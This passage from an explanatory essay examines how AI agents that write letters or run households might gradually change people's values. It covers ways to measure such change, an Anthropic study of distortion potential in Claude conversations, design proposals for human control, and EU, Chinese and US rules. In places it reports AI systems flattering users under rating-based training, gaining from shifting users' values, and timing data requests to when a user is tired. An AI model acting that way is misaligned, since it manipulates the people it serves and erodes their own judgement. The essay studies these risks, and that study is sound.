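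Scenarios can also reveal unspoken norms. When Swierstra asks his students to write down the moral norms they follow in his class, they list ones that people often break, such as arriving on time, listening respectfully and switching off their phones. They also follow many norms that they can't name. A story about a town where nobody writes their own letters might help readers notice a norm of friendship while they still hold it. This partly answers the worry that writers who look for future controversies will miss changes that nobody argues about.

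### Checking old scenarios against events

The obesity scenarios are now old enough to check. In the scenario with the scornful narrator, people match their diets to their genes, snacks carry labels advising buyers to consult their gene maps, and obesity becomes rare. By 2020, gene-matched diets were a niche product and obesity was still common in western Europe, where the story takes place. Many people still blamed individuals for their weight, but they were already doing so when Swierstra and Keulartz were writing, so this hardly counts as a successful forecast.

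Swierstra and Keulartz did identify an important uncertainty, whether there would be an effective drug. American regulators approved semaglutide, a weekly injection, for weight loss in 2021, a year after the story is set. The drug came from research on diabetes and gut hormones rather than from the genetic profiling in the story.

The moral content is harder to score. The three scenarios are alternatives without probabilities, so one will always fit best and none can receive a Brier score. Swierstra says that scenarios explore soft impacts rather than predict them, because people decide how to respond to a technology. This is reasonable, but a designer still needs a way to tell which scenarios are useful. Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of techno-moral scenarios with later events.

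The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Ethical foresight in action* describes a pilot that tested whether such scenarios are useful. One group discussed techno-ethical scenarios, and a control group discussed the same information in a short factual form. The organisers sat in on the discussions and found that the control group's discussion often lacked depth. However, the organisers knew which group was which, and they were judging the quality of a 90-minute conversation, not whether anything said in it would come true.

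The contraceptive pill gives some reason to think that value shifts can be predicted. Swierstra points out that pessimists in the 1950s correctly expected contraception to let women break with the sexual morality of the time. Most people today disagree with them only about whether this was bad. But people easily remember the critics who turned out to be right, so one case is weak evidence of how often such warnings are accurate.

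### Assessment during development

Constructive technology assessment examines a technology's social effects while its designers can still change it. *Beyond checklists* (2015) proposes an ethical version and illustrates it with telecare, in which nurses and doctors monitor patients at a distance. It criticises checklists of ethical issues for covering only harms, holding moral standards fixed and ignoring differences between users. A checklist of harms would miss that telecare nurses, who cannot see their patients, are less likely to stereotype them by age or ethnicity. Designers using one would also find it hard to predict that heart patients would leave their monitors off at work and on public transport for fear that the beeping would reveal their illness.

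The alternative is to follow a technology through its design and use, looking at users' everyday lives and the kind of people they become. This includes studying non-users, because a technology changes norms for them too. For example, people without mobile phones came under pressure to be reachable all the time. For letter-writing agents, this approach would mean following a few dozen users and their friends through a pilot and adjusting the agent along the way.

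*Beyond checklists* holds that no one can judge a technology from a neutral position, because the technology also shapes the standards people judge it by. This makes it more important to record those standards early. If the woman's friends say before the pilot what they would mind about a letter from an agent, researchers can later tell whether the letters improved or the friends stopped minding.

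### Surveys, vignettes and staggered access

Once an agent is on sale, the simplest method is to repeat a value survey every year or two. Researchers can question a fresh sample each time or return to the same people, and the two designs detect different changes. Suppose older residents of a town rate the importance of writing your own letters at 5 out of 6, and young residents rate it at 3. If older residents who make up a tenth of the town die or move away, and young newcomers with the same views as the other young residents replace them, the town's average falls by 0.2. Fresh samples would show this fall, while repeat interviews with the same people would show that none of them had changed their rating.

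Moral vignettes are short stories in which researchers randomly vary one detail. Suppose Nadia's friend loses her father and then receives a kind letter. Half of the respondents read that Nadia wrote the letter, and the other half read that her agent wrote and sent it without her reading it. Everyone then rates how good a friend Nadia is, out of 10.

| | Nadia wrote it | Her agent wrote it | Gap |
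|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 8.1 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Six years later | 8.2 | 7.4 | 0.8 |

In these invented figures, people care much less than before about who writes a letter, though they might still rate friendship itself 6 out of 6. The gap also wouldn't change if everyone rated everything higher.

Neither method shows whether agents caused a change. To test this, a firm could withhold its agent from a random group of customers, or release it in different towns at different times, in random order. Suppose it starts with 20 towns out of 60. If the score for the value falls by 0.08 points in those towns over the first year and by 0.03 in the other 40, the best estimate of the agent's effect is the difference, a fall of 0.05 points. Once the last towns get the agent, the firm has no towns without it to compare them with. If that happens in the third year, the test could miss changes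 as slow as that of the woman who stopped writing to her friends, which took six years.

Researchers can use text to look further back. De Wildt and van de Poel have traced values in large text collections with topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur together. A researcher can then count how often a value comes up each year, even if people haven't settled on a name for it. But writers may mention a value most when it is under threat, just as Swierstra's students named the norms that people break. If newspapers mention personal letters three times as often, people may be valuing them more, or the letters may be disappearing. And once agents write much of the text, the counts will partly reflect the agents.

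### How many people a study needs

The earlier rule of thumb for sample sizes comes from two standards that a study usually aims to meet. If there is no true difference between two groups, it should report one only 5% of the time, and if there is a true difference of the size researchers care about, it should find it 80% of the time. Measure the difference *d* in standard deviations and let *n* be the number of people in each group. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of √(2/*n*). It must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to pass the test, and the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80% of studies to pass. So *d* = 2.8√(2/*n*), or

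*n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 15.7/*d*².

Detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations therefore requires about 390 people in each group, and detecting a shift of 0.05 requires about 6,300. If researchers question the same people before and after, and the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first answer roughly halves the 6,300 to 3,200. If they instead assign whole towns to each group and question 100 people per town, even a slight resemblance between people in the same town (a correlation of 0.02) nearly triples the 6,300 to about 18,700, or 187 towns in each group.

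Value shifts are also harder to detect when researchers don't know which outcomes an agent will affect. They might measure 60, including attitudes, letters and interest in politics. If the agent affects none of them, a 5% error rate for each test will produce about three false alarms on average. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 95% chance of at least one. Dividing the error rate by 60 would correct for this, but detecting a shift of 0.05 would then require about 14,000 people in each group.

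Repeating the study is often more informative. Suppose the agent affects three of the 60 outcomes. On average, the first study will find 2.4 of them and raise 2.85 false alarms, so more than half of its findings will be wrong. If the researchers then test only those findings on new people, about 1.9 true effects and only 0.14 false ones will appear again. A good scenario also reduces false alarms, because it gives researchers a reason to start with five outcomes instead of 60.

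### Why values are harder to track

After six years, the woman may mean something different by "keeping in touch", whereas a millimetre of mercury means the same thing before and after treatment in a drug trial. Researchers can ask her what the phrase covers, or how often she has seen each friend. Vignettes help because they describe a specific act, but people's understanding of them can change too. In ten years, respondents may take "her agent wrote it" to mean that the agent first asked Nadia for her memories of the dead man.

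People's values also change for reasons unrelated to agents, such as a war or a recession. A control group can separate these influences from the agent's, but only if its members don't also receive letters from agents. If they experience half of the agent's effect, the study will measure a true shift of 0.05 standard deviations as 0.025, and it will need four times as many people to detect it, about 25,000 in each group.

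Eventually the only people without agents may be those who refuse them. They would make a poor control group for measuring how agents change values, because they probably cared more about doing things themselves to begin with. *Beyond checklists* describes non-use as a deliberate choice and notes that non-users have to defend older moral routines. Having to defend them could still make non-users good informants about what has changed.

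### A study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest search for such effects in ordinary use, though it studied a chatbot. It used a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the study at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations and the researchers saw only ratings and summaries.

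A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of risk:

- Reality distortion potential means that a conversation could give the user false beliefs. In severe cases Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information.
- Value judgement distortion potential means that the user leaves moral judgements to Claude. In severe cases the user does so systematically, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance".
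- Action distortion potential means that the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values. In severe cases the user does this across many areas of life.

Anthropic puts the rate of severe potential at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild potential was much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

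To check Opus 4.5's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, three for these risks and four for conditions that might make them worse, such as emotional attachment. Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rater who always answered "mild" would come within one level unless the person had chosen "severe". The test was also too small to confirm rates this low. A rate of 1 in 2,100 implies about 700 severe value judgement cases in the whole sample, and Opus 4.5 could have produced all of them by wrongly rating 1 in 150 of the screened conversations as severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

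In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential of any kind had higher approval than average. Approval was below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement, often because they said they regretted it. It stayed above average where they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. A firm that relied on these ratings to detect harm would therefore miss users who hadn't noticed they were harmed.

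In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues cannot say why. Better models may have given users fewer basic failures to report. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 rated conversations show potential distortion and 300 are complaints about basic failures. If the complaints fall to 100, the same 30 conversations rise from 3% to 3.75% of the total.

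#### Potential and change

Sharma and colleagues chose the word "potential" because they could not see users' values. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, so she could override what the patient wants, but this doesn't show that she has. Similarly, a man who asks Claude whether he is a good person may ignore the answer. They also analysed each conversation on its own, so they had no earlier record of the user to compare it with.

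The researchers looked for signs that the potential effects had actually occurred. They found signs of false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of effects on users' actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent romantic or family messages that Claude drafted, then written things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no signs of effects on value judgements, but they don't take this as evidence that none occurred, because they relied on what users revealed in the same conversation and had no clear example on which to test the classifier.

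Changes in values would be hard to detect this way even with complete data. A person who regrets a message still holds the values it went against, but someone whose values have changed will probably approve of what she did, and so leave no sign of the kind the researchers were looking for. The woman with the letter-writing agent would have nothing to regret, and she might not even have a conversation for them to read.

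Anthropic was studying its own product and using its own models as judges. It had a commercial interest in low rates, though it also published unwelcome results, including the upward trend. Claude and the model judging it may also share a slant, in which case the judge could rate slanted answers as balanced. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts so that others can rate other assistants, but few outsiders have access to a million private conversations. Sharma and colleagues also call for interviews, studies that follow users across many conversations, and randomised trials. If Anthropic gave a random sample of new users the story about Nadia in their first week and again every year, it could begin to test whether the people who delegate their judgements to Claude are the ones whose values change.

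## What designers can do

Detecting a value shift in the third year does customers little good unless the firm can still change its product. Such changes can be slow, as they were for ride-hailing apps such as Uber. According to TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* (2023), these apps need to respect values like privacy and transparency, but it emerged only after people were using them that they were also contributing to violence against women, including sexual assault, rape and murder. Companies then took a while to screen drivers better, let passengers share their rides with trusted contacts and add an emergency button.

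Women's safety was an old value that had become relevant to a new technology, ride-hailing apps. The risk was arguably foreseeable, since the apps put passengers alone in cars with strangers. The victims also knew they had been harmed, whereas people whose values an agent has changed may not see any harm to report.

### Three features for changing values

In his 2018 article on design, van de Poel proposed adaptability, flexibility and robustness as features that help a system cope when values change during use. A household assistant might work for Anna, Jonas and their twelve-year-old daughter Mia, ordering food, planning meals, setting the heating and answering people who want to visit.

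A system is adaptable if people can change its composition or configuration. Van der Weij and colleagues give the example of apps with adjustable settings. Anna could tell the assistant to protect two shared dinners a week. The assistant's maker could later add a way for visitors to ask for a person.

Flexibility in use means that people can use a product in different ways without altering it. If saving energy starts to matter more to a family, a thermostat that they can set by hand lets them respond. The assistant could keep a shopping list for a family that wants to do everything else itself, or teach Mia a recipe instead of ordering the meal.

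Designers can make an assistant value-robust, so that it remains good enough if people come to rank or understand their values differently. This differs from technical robustness, which means that the assistant still works when, for example, the supermarket redesigns its website. To achieve value robustness, designers list several sets of values and choose the design with the best average score across them. Suppose one version scores 9 for families who put convenience first, but only 3 for those who put eating together first and 3 for those who put privacy first, for an average of 5. Another version scores 7, 6 and 6, which averages 6.3, so the designers choose it, even though families who want convenience would prefer the first. The average is only as reliable as the designers' list, and it treats every set of values as equally likely.

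These features can conflict. Van der Weij and colleagues note that designers may achieve technical robustness by reducing adaptability and flexibility, for instance by locking the heating controls so that Mia can't break anything.

A bigger limitation is that they recommend the three features particularly for value change with external causes. If the assistant itself causes the change, adaptability may speed it up. Suppose the assistant keeps serving separate meals at convenient times, and the family gradually cares less about eating together. An adaptable assistant would learn this and serve even more separate meals. It would keep fitting the family's values while continuing to change them. Flexibility in use offers somewhat more protection because the family can still cook and eat together, but this only helps if they still want to.

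### Moral reasoning and meta-values

*AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (Van de Poel, 2023) distinguishes three causes of unintended consequences. Designers may have been careless. They may have lacked knowledge they could not reasonably have been expected to have. Or the outcome may still have been open because it depended on later events and choices outside their control, which Van de Poel calls indeterminacy. More care before release addresses only the first cause. The other two matter more when agents adapt without human intervention, because the agents' behaviour then depends on how they develop after release.

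Some researchers therefore want to build moral reasoning into AI systems, so that the systems keep their own development within acceptable limits. Van de Poel thinks this may well produce more unintended consequences and less human control. His first reason is that artificial moral intelligence was still far off in 2023, partly because we don't fully understand our own moral abilities. This reason may have weakened since then, as language models now discuss moral questions fluently. But agents built on them still often violate social norms.

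His second reason is that moral reasoning would not remove ignorance or indeterminacy. Systems that people build to better control their surroundings also tend to be more complex and more tightly coupled, so an unexpected event in one part quickly disrupts the others. Suppose the assistant concludes that Jonas's father is lonely and moves the family's main dinner to Sunday so that he can come. The agent that runs Mia's football club reschedules her training, and other families' agents respond to that. Each agent has a decent reason, but the families end up with a weekly routine that nobody chose.

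This argument relies on the history of technology rather than on trials of such agents, and its strength depends on what moral reasoning allows an agent to do. If the assistant uses moral reasoning only to refuse certain actions, such as lying to a visitor, the reasoning would probably cause few new side effects. Van de Poel's worry applies better to an assistant that may rearrange people's lives on moral grounds.

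Van de Poel proposes keeping the evolution of AI systems under meaningful human control. The term comes from debates about military drones, where it meant that people should make decisions to kill, with adequate information and time to reflect. He thinks such control over evolving systems requires meta-values, such as reversibility, adaptability, accountability and transparency, which limit how a system may change. Designers would build them in as hard constraints that the system can't unlearn. The household assistant might store a copy of itself every month and record why its behaviour changed, so that the family could return to an earlier version. Van de Poel is inclined to leave fairness and the avoidance of harm out of these meta-values, because what counts as fair or harmful depends more on context and may itself change.

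Leaving people room to intervene in a system also leaves them room to misuse it. Van de Poel responds that designers should decide case by case. A chain saw that runs only while the user presses a second switch restricts people, but the gain in safety justifies this. In other cases, some misuse may be worth accepting so that people can correct the system.

Another objection is that people may come to rank the meta-values differently. For example, transparency can conflict with privacy, because a complete record of how the assistant has changed is also a record of the family's life. A constraint that nobody can alter would settle that conflict permanently, even if people's rankings later changed.

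The hardest problem with value change is that designers can reverse changes to the assistant but not to people's values. Van de Poel says it would be unrealistic to require all the consequences of AI to be reversible. If Anna restored the version from three years ago, it would bring back shared dinners for a family that no longer wanted them, and they would probably reinstall the new version within a week.

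### Which self the agent should serve

Even a reversible assistant needs an objective, and if the family's values can change, the designer has to decide which values count. Micah Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

An invented example shows how they differ. Every week for ten weeks, the assistant either leaves the family's shared dinners alone or serves separate meals. The family initially rates a week of shared dinners at 6 and a week of separate meals at 2. After one week of separate meals, their values change permanently, and they rate separate meals at 9 and shared dinners at 5. Without the assistant, they would have gone on eating together and kept their old values.

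| Objective | Which values count | Ten weeks shared | Ten weeks separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those held in each week | 60 | 83 |
| Final | Those held at the end | 60 | 90 |
| Initial | Those held at the start | 60 | 20 |
| Natural shifts | Those they would have had without the assistant | 60 | 20 |
| Constrained real-time | Those held in each week, but the assistant may not change them | 60 | Ruled out |
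| Myopic | Current ones, looking only one week ahead | 6 (first week) | 2 (first week) |
| Privileged | A set the designer considers correct | 60 (old) or 50 (new) | 20 (old) or 90 (new) |
| Unambiguous | Old and new, and neither may lose | Allowed | Ruled out |

The real-time and final objectives reward the assistant for changing the family. Recommenders that learn to maximise clicks over time come closest to the real-time objective. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers resembles the final objective, because people rate an answer after it may have influenced them. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

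Under most of the other objectives, the agent leaves the dinners alone. Like the boy who hated his first piano lesson, the family might have come to love the change, but they would not get to find out, even though the result may look like success.

Serving people's initial values doesn't rule out influence either. Suppose the man in the earlier example already believes in conspiracy theories when his assistant learns his values, and later loses interest in them by chance. The assistant would then have a reason to lead him back to them. Asking him regularly what he wants might not help, because a man who believes the theories may ask for more of them. The natural-shifts objective allows for changes that would have happened anyway, but not for helping people improve beyond that. The privileged objective works only if the designer has picked the right values.

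Making an assistant short-sighted is only a partial solution. It can remove an incentive to change people, since the agent that narrowed a woman's tastes gained from doing so only after many rounds. More generally, Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple setting where a person's values can change only once, real-time scoring over a long enough period rewards changing them if the person's ratings would then be higher on average in the long run. But a short horizon can also lead an agent to ignore later harm. Clickbait gets clicks now but loses trust over time, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead will keep serving it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

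### Limits on influence

Some later work tries to limit an AI system's influence instead of finding the one self it should serve. Kanwal and Tran object that Carroll and colleagues' unambiguous standard would often recommend doing nothing, and they consider influence natural and unavoidable. They would let a system pursue a person's well-being only within five constraints. It should not:

- set her short-term wants against her long-term commitments,
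- lead her somewhere she would later reject,
- shift her preferences too far or too fast,
- make her factual beliefs less accurate, or
- close off her options when it is unsure what she wants.

To apply the limit on shifting preferences, designers estimate how far a person's preferences differ from what they would have been under some reference policy, and cap the sum of that difference over time. If the limit is 1 unit and the assistant causes a lasting shift of 0.05 units, counted every week, the total reaches the limit after 20 weeks, even if the person welcomes the change. A fixed limit therefore suits a trial of known length better than an assistant that stays for decades. It is also hard to enforce, because a shift that small is barely detectable in a study of thousands of people, let alone in one person.

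Kanwal and Tran don't specify how large these limits should be. They suggest that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, which seems right. A recipe website needs much less scrutiny than an assistant that runs a home.

A designer also has to decide whether an apparent change is real. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines whether an AI should follow a person's latest moral preferences, earlier ones or some combination. Some participants considered fewer features of the cases in later sessions. Their earlier judgements may be the better guide if they had stopped weighing all the information, but the later ones may be better if they had worked out what mattered to them. The same question would arise if Anna approved her assistant's menus faster every month.

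Updating too slowly is also a problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* favours assistants that adapt, because in its model an assistant with an outdated picture of the user makes her lag behind changing conditions. But updating quickly does not protect the user when the assistant caused the change it is learning from.

### Why no default is neutral

An agent built to avoid these problems by never influencing anyone's values may freeze those values instead. Suppose that at twelve, Mia gives cooking a weight of 0.3. Without the assistant, she would have learned to cook and given it 0.6 by eighteen. With the assistant, she stays at 0.3, so she cares about cooking half as much as she otherwise would have. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with what would have happened without the agent, so an agent can influence someone a great deal by keeping her as she is.

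The life Mia would otherwise have had isn't always a good standard, though. If she would have learned from her relatives that cooking is women's work, an assistant that matched that outcome would help preserve the belief. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparing an AI's effects with no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. For education, they suggest comparing an AI with a human tutor. Choosing any baseline involves a judgement about how people ought to develop.

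Once an assistant is responsible for a household's dinner, whatever it does will make some way of living easier, whether it plans a shared meal at six, serves everyone separately or asks every morning. Designers can restrict the assistant to help that people wouldn't regret however their values might change, but it will then often do very little. Or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. A useful home assistant will probably require the second approach. Its designers can at least say which default they picked and why, and make it easy to change.

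### Gradual introduction as a moral experiment

Designers' judgements may be wrong, so it helps to try them on a small scale first. Van de Poel regards the introduction of any new technology as an experiment on society. He would ask whether a given way of experimenting with a technology is acceptable, rather than whether the technology itself is. Van der Weij and colleagues recommend small trials because large-scale introduction can be risky and hard to reverse. They would combine prototypes with questionnaires and focus groups, and keep redesigning the product throughout its life.

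The maker of the household assistant might start with 200 homes for six months, then expand to 2,000 and then to 20,000. Before each stage, it would decide what result would make it stop. TU Delft also concludes from ride-hailing that designers should discover neglected values as early as possible, ideally in a pilot.

Small pilots are good at finding common problems that appear quickly, but they can easily miss rare ones. Suppose the assistant leads to a serious harm in one home in 5,000 over six months. A trial in 200 homes has a 4% chance of including at least one such case, and a trial would need about 15,000 homes to have a 95% chance. Assaults by drivers may have been too rare for a modest pilot to reveal, although someone could have foreseen them without one. A pilot would also miss changes that take years and those that begin only when most of a town has an assistant.

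Treating the introduction as an experiment also raises a question of consent. Anna and Jonas can agree to take part, but Jonas's father may have to arrange visits through a machine without having agreed to it. Designers could ask regular visitors for consent and interview them too, but they couldn't do this for everyone who writes to the family.

### How much autonomy to allow

Designers can also limit what an agent does on its own. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of control that a model can have. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, the model chooses between paths; at the third, it selects tools; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest, it writes and runs new code beyond limits that people have set.

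Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, products and news reports, and concluded that risks to people increase as people give up control. For example, an early mistake can lead to others, and an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. They also describe how, in 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared warning systems and discovered the error. Mitchell and colleagues therefore favour semi-autonomous agents, which keep some of the benefits while leaving people able to refuse.

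Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could help us understand intelligence and counterbalance human error, and that a capable enough system could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even such a system should remain under some human control, and they see no clear benefit in removing it entirely. Their view is plausible, but in their review they weigh possible benefits and harms without measuring how often either occurs.

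The definition of "fully autonomous" matters. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) also argues against full autonomy, but defines it as the ability to develop one's own objectives without responsible human oversight. An agent could write new code all day for a goal a person gave it without meeting this definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, and it lists over-reliance and targeted manipulation among the risks of systems with much less autonomy.

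A ban on full autonomy would not necessarily protect people's values. The household assistant could change what the family thinks of dinner by choosing from a fixed list of meals, and the letter-writing agent could take over a friendship without any new code.

A finer control that sets the user's role for each task may work better. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from an agent's capability, so a very capable agent can still leave much to its user. It defines five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Anna might only observe the heating, approve the shopping and collaborate on a letter to Jonas's father, because writing to him is part of what she values. But people who have to approve many things often stop reading them, so a designer who wants Anna to keep writing should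 have the agent ask her for the first sentence instead of her approval.

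## What regulators can do

An assistant could ask its user for the first sentence of a letter, but its maker has little commercial reason to build it that way if a rival's assistant writes the whole letter. A regulator could hold every maker to the same rule, so that none would lose customers by following it. This would be legally difficult because most legal duties concern harm to a person that somebody intended or could reasonably have foreseen, and a change in values may be neither foreseen nor felt as harm.

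Suppose Elena gets an agent that runs her errands and works better the more it knows about her. It asks for access to her location, then her bank statements, then her messages. Each request is honest, and agreeing saves her some trouble. In the first month, the agent's users refuse 40% of its requests. Two years later they refuse 5% and have come to think privacy matters less in general, a change the agent's maker never intended. Elena now lets the agent read her friends' messages to her without asking them, which she would once have considered a betrayal.

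### Foreseeability and liability

In 1961 the Privy Council ruled on a fire that had burned a wharf in Sydney Harbour after a ship leaked furnace oil into the water. It held that the ship's charterers were not liable in negligence for the fire, because they could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. Two years later the House of Lords held the Post Office liable for burns to a boy in Edinburgh, who had knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole that its workers had left open and caused an explosion. The Post Office was liable because anyone could have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child, even though the explosion itself was unforeseeable.

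In such cases, the kind of harm must have been foreseeable, but the route to it need not have been. This helps someone suing over a change in values, because kinds of effect are easier to predict than the routes to them. Elena's agent asks for personal data all day, so its maker could hardly claim that it was unforeseeable that users would become less guarded. But Elena would also have to prove damage, and she doesn't think she has suffered any.

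The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, sold from 9 December 2026. Claimants do not have to prove that the maker was at fault. They can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for a change in what they value. A maker has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. If the maker still controls the product, as with an agent it keeps updating, that knowledge includes what was learned after release.

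Liability can discourage a firm from surveying users to find out whether its agents have changed their values, because finding a change creates evidence against the firm. A legal duty to check would remove the advantage that firms can gain by not asking and then pleading ignorance.

### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems, and has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German network regulator, in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, break the ban into four conditions that must all hold:

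- Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- It deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. People become appreciably less able to make an informed decision, and take one they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

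The word "effect" means that nobody has to intend the distortion. The European Commission adds that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn it better ratings, without any human wanting this. Elena's agent could meet the second condition if it had learned that she agrees to almost anything when she is tired, and saved its requests for late at night. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the maker has taken suitable precautions against likely significant harm.

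In the original case, however, the agent asks openly and gives true reasons, which looks more like lawful persuasion. The guidelines do describe subliminal techniques as able to affect people's "value- and opinion-formation" without their noticing, but the examples are mostly hidden stimuli, such as images that flash by too quickly to see, whereas Elena saw every request.

The harm condition is also hard to meet. The Act's recitals describe significant harm as a sufficiently important effect on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. Elena is healthy and no poorer. The European Commission would consider how many people an effect reaches, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. It also recognises that psychological harm may build up slowly, so the two-year delay would not protect a maker whose agent had made people ill. But the Commission wants authorities to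 read the ban narrowly, because a firm that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Children have somewhat more protection. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it doesn't require proof that the system impaired their ability to make an informed decision. In discussing this ban, the European Commission warns that exploitation could help shape children's values and beliefs. The ban might apply to the case of Leo, who grew up with agents, but only if the agents had exploited his age in a way likely to cause him significant harm.

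Ordinary data protection law would probably do more for Elena than either ban. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a firm may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, which preserves some privacy even after people have stopped asking for it. But the authorities that enforce the regulation rely partly on complaints, and people who care less about privacy will presumably complain less.

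### Powerful models and high-risk systems

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must examine four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. The code defines this as the risk of enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. Elena's agent affects what a large population values, but not as part of a strategy.

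Signatories must also look for other risks to society, drawing on examples that include privacy and public mental health. They consider whether a risk grows with the number of users and whether its effects would be hard to reverse. A conscientious developer could list the erosion of privacy as one of these risks. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers actual effects as well as reasonably foreseeable ones, so an unforeseen shift in values could qualify once someone had found it. But the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, which an agent that runs errands may not need.

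The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed the mention of democratic processes in the definition of manipulation but found the wording too abstract to act on. It wanted the code to name concrete threats, such as synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting. Such a list would be easier to enforce but even less likely to include a gradual change in people's views on privacy.

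The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer to requiring providers to keep looking for unforeseen effects. Providers must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and continue collecting data after release. In 2026, lawmakers postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

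These rules would not cover Elena's agent, because running errands is not a listed use. They would apply if her employer used the agent to decide whom to promote, but the provider would monitor only whether the system still met the Act's requirements. Privacy is a fundamental right in the EU, but a person's right to privacy is not violated just because they stop caring about it.

### China's rules on human-like services

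The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), which took effect on 15 July 2026. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, described the measures as an attempt to curb emotional dependency on companion bots. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating, and that offer continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants without such interaction are exempt, so the measures don't apply to Elena's agent unless it keeps her company as well as running errands.

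If the rules cover Elena's agent, several provisions are relevant to her case. Providers may not generate content that draws out people's private information or tricks them into giving it. If officials read this ban broadly, it might cover even honest requests. Providers need separate consent before training on sensitive personal data, and must let users copy and delete their chat histories. They must also remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use, but this would not help Elena, who talks to her agent for a few minutes at a time over two years.

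The rules apply much better to Martin, who came to prefer his assistant to his friends. They bar providers from flattering users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer, and from making the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. These two prohibitions address what happened to him more directly than any other rule discussed here.

Providers must assess safety when they launch a service, add functions to it, or reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They report on matters such as training data, hours of use and users' ages, but they need not ask what users value. Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000), though officials can also shut a service down.

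Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *Precise Regulation of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* that the definitions need work and that the rules identify vulnerable people too crudely. They propose considering users' mental state and testing for risks in advance. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), Chinese regulators issued separate measures in March 2026 that require expert review of some high-risk AI activities affecting human behaviour, emotions or health. These measures may apply to agents with no emotional side.

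### American companion chatbot laws

New York and California regulate AI companions mainly through disclosure and emergency procedures. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a similar procedure and adds protections for children, such as reminders to take a break. Neither law covers tools meant only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance.

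These laws would not address most of what happened to Elena, even if her agent counted as a companion. She already knows that it is a machine, and California lets people sue over violations only if they have suffered an actual injury.

*Value Embedding and Procedural Defence* (Xin, 2026) compares the two American laws with a draft of China's rules. According to Xin, the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and let users decide what relationship they want with it, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. Under the Chinese approach, regulators treat users as vulnerable and expect designers to build values into the AI. In Elena's case, the American approach would respect a choice her agent helped shape. The Chinese approach could protect her earlier view of privacy, but only if officials had decided it was worth protecting.

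### Making mistakes cheap to correct

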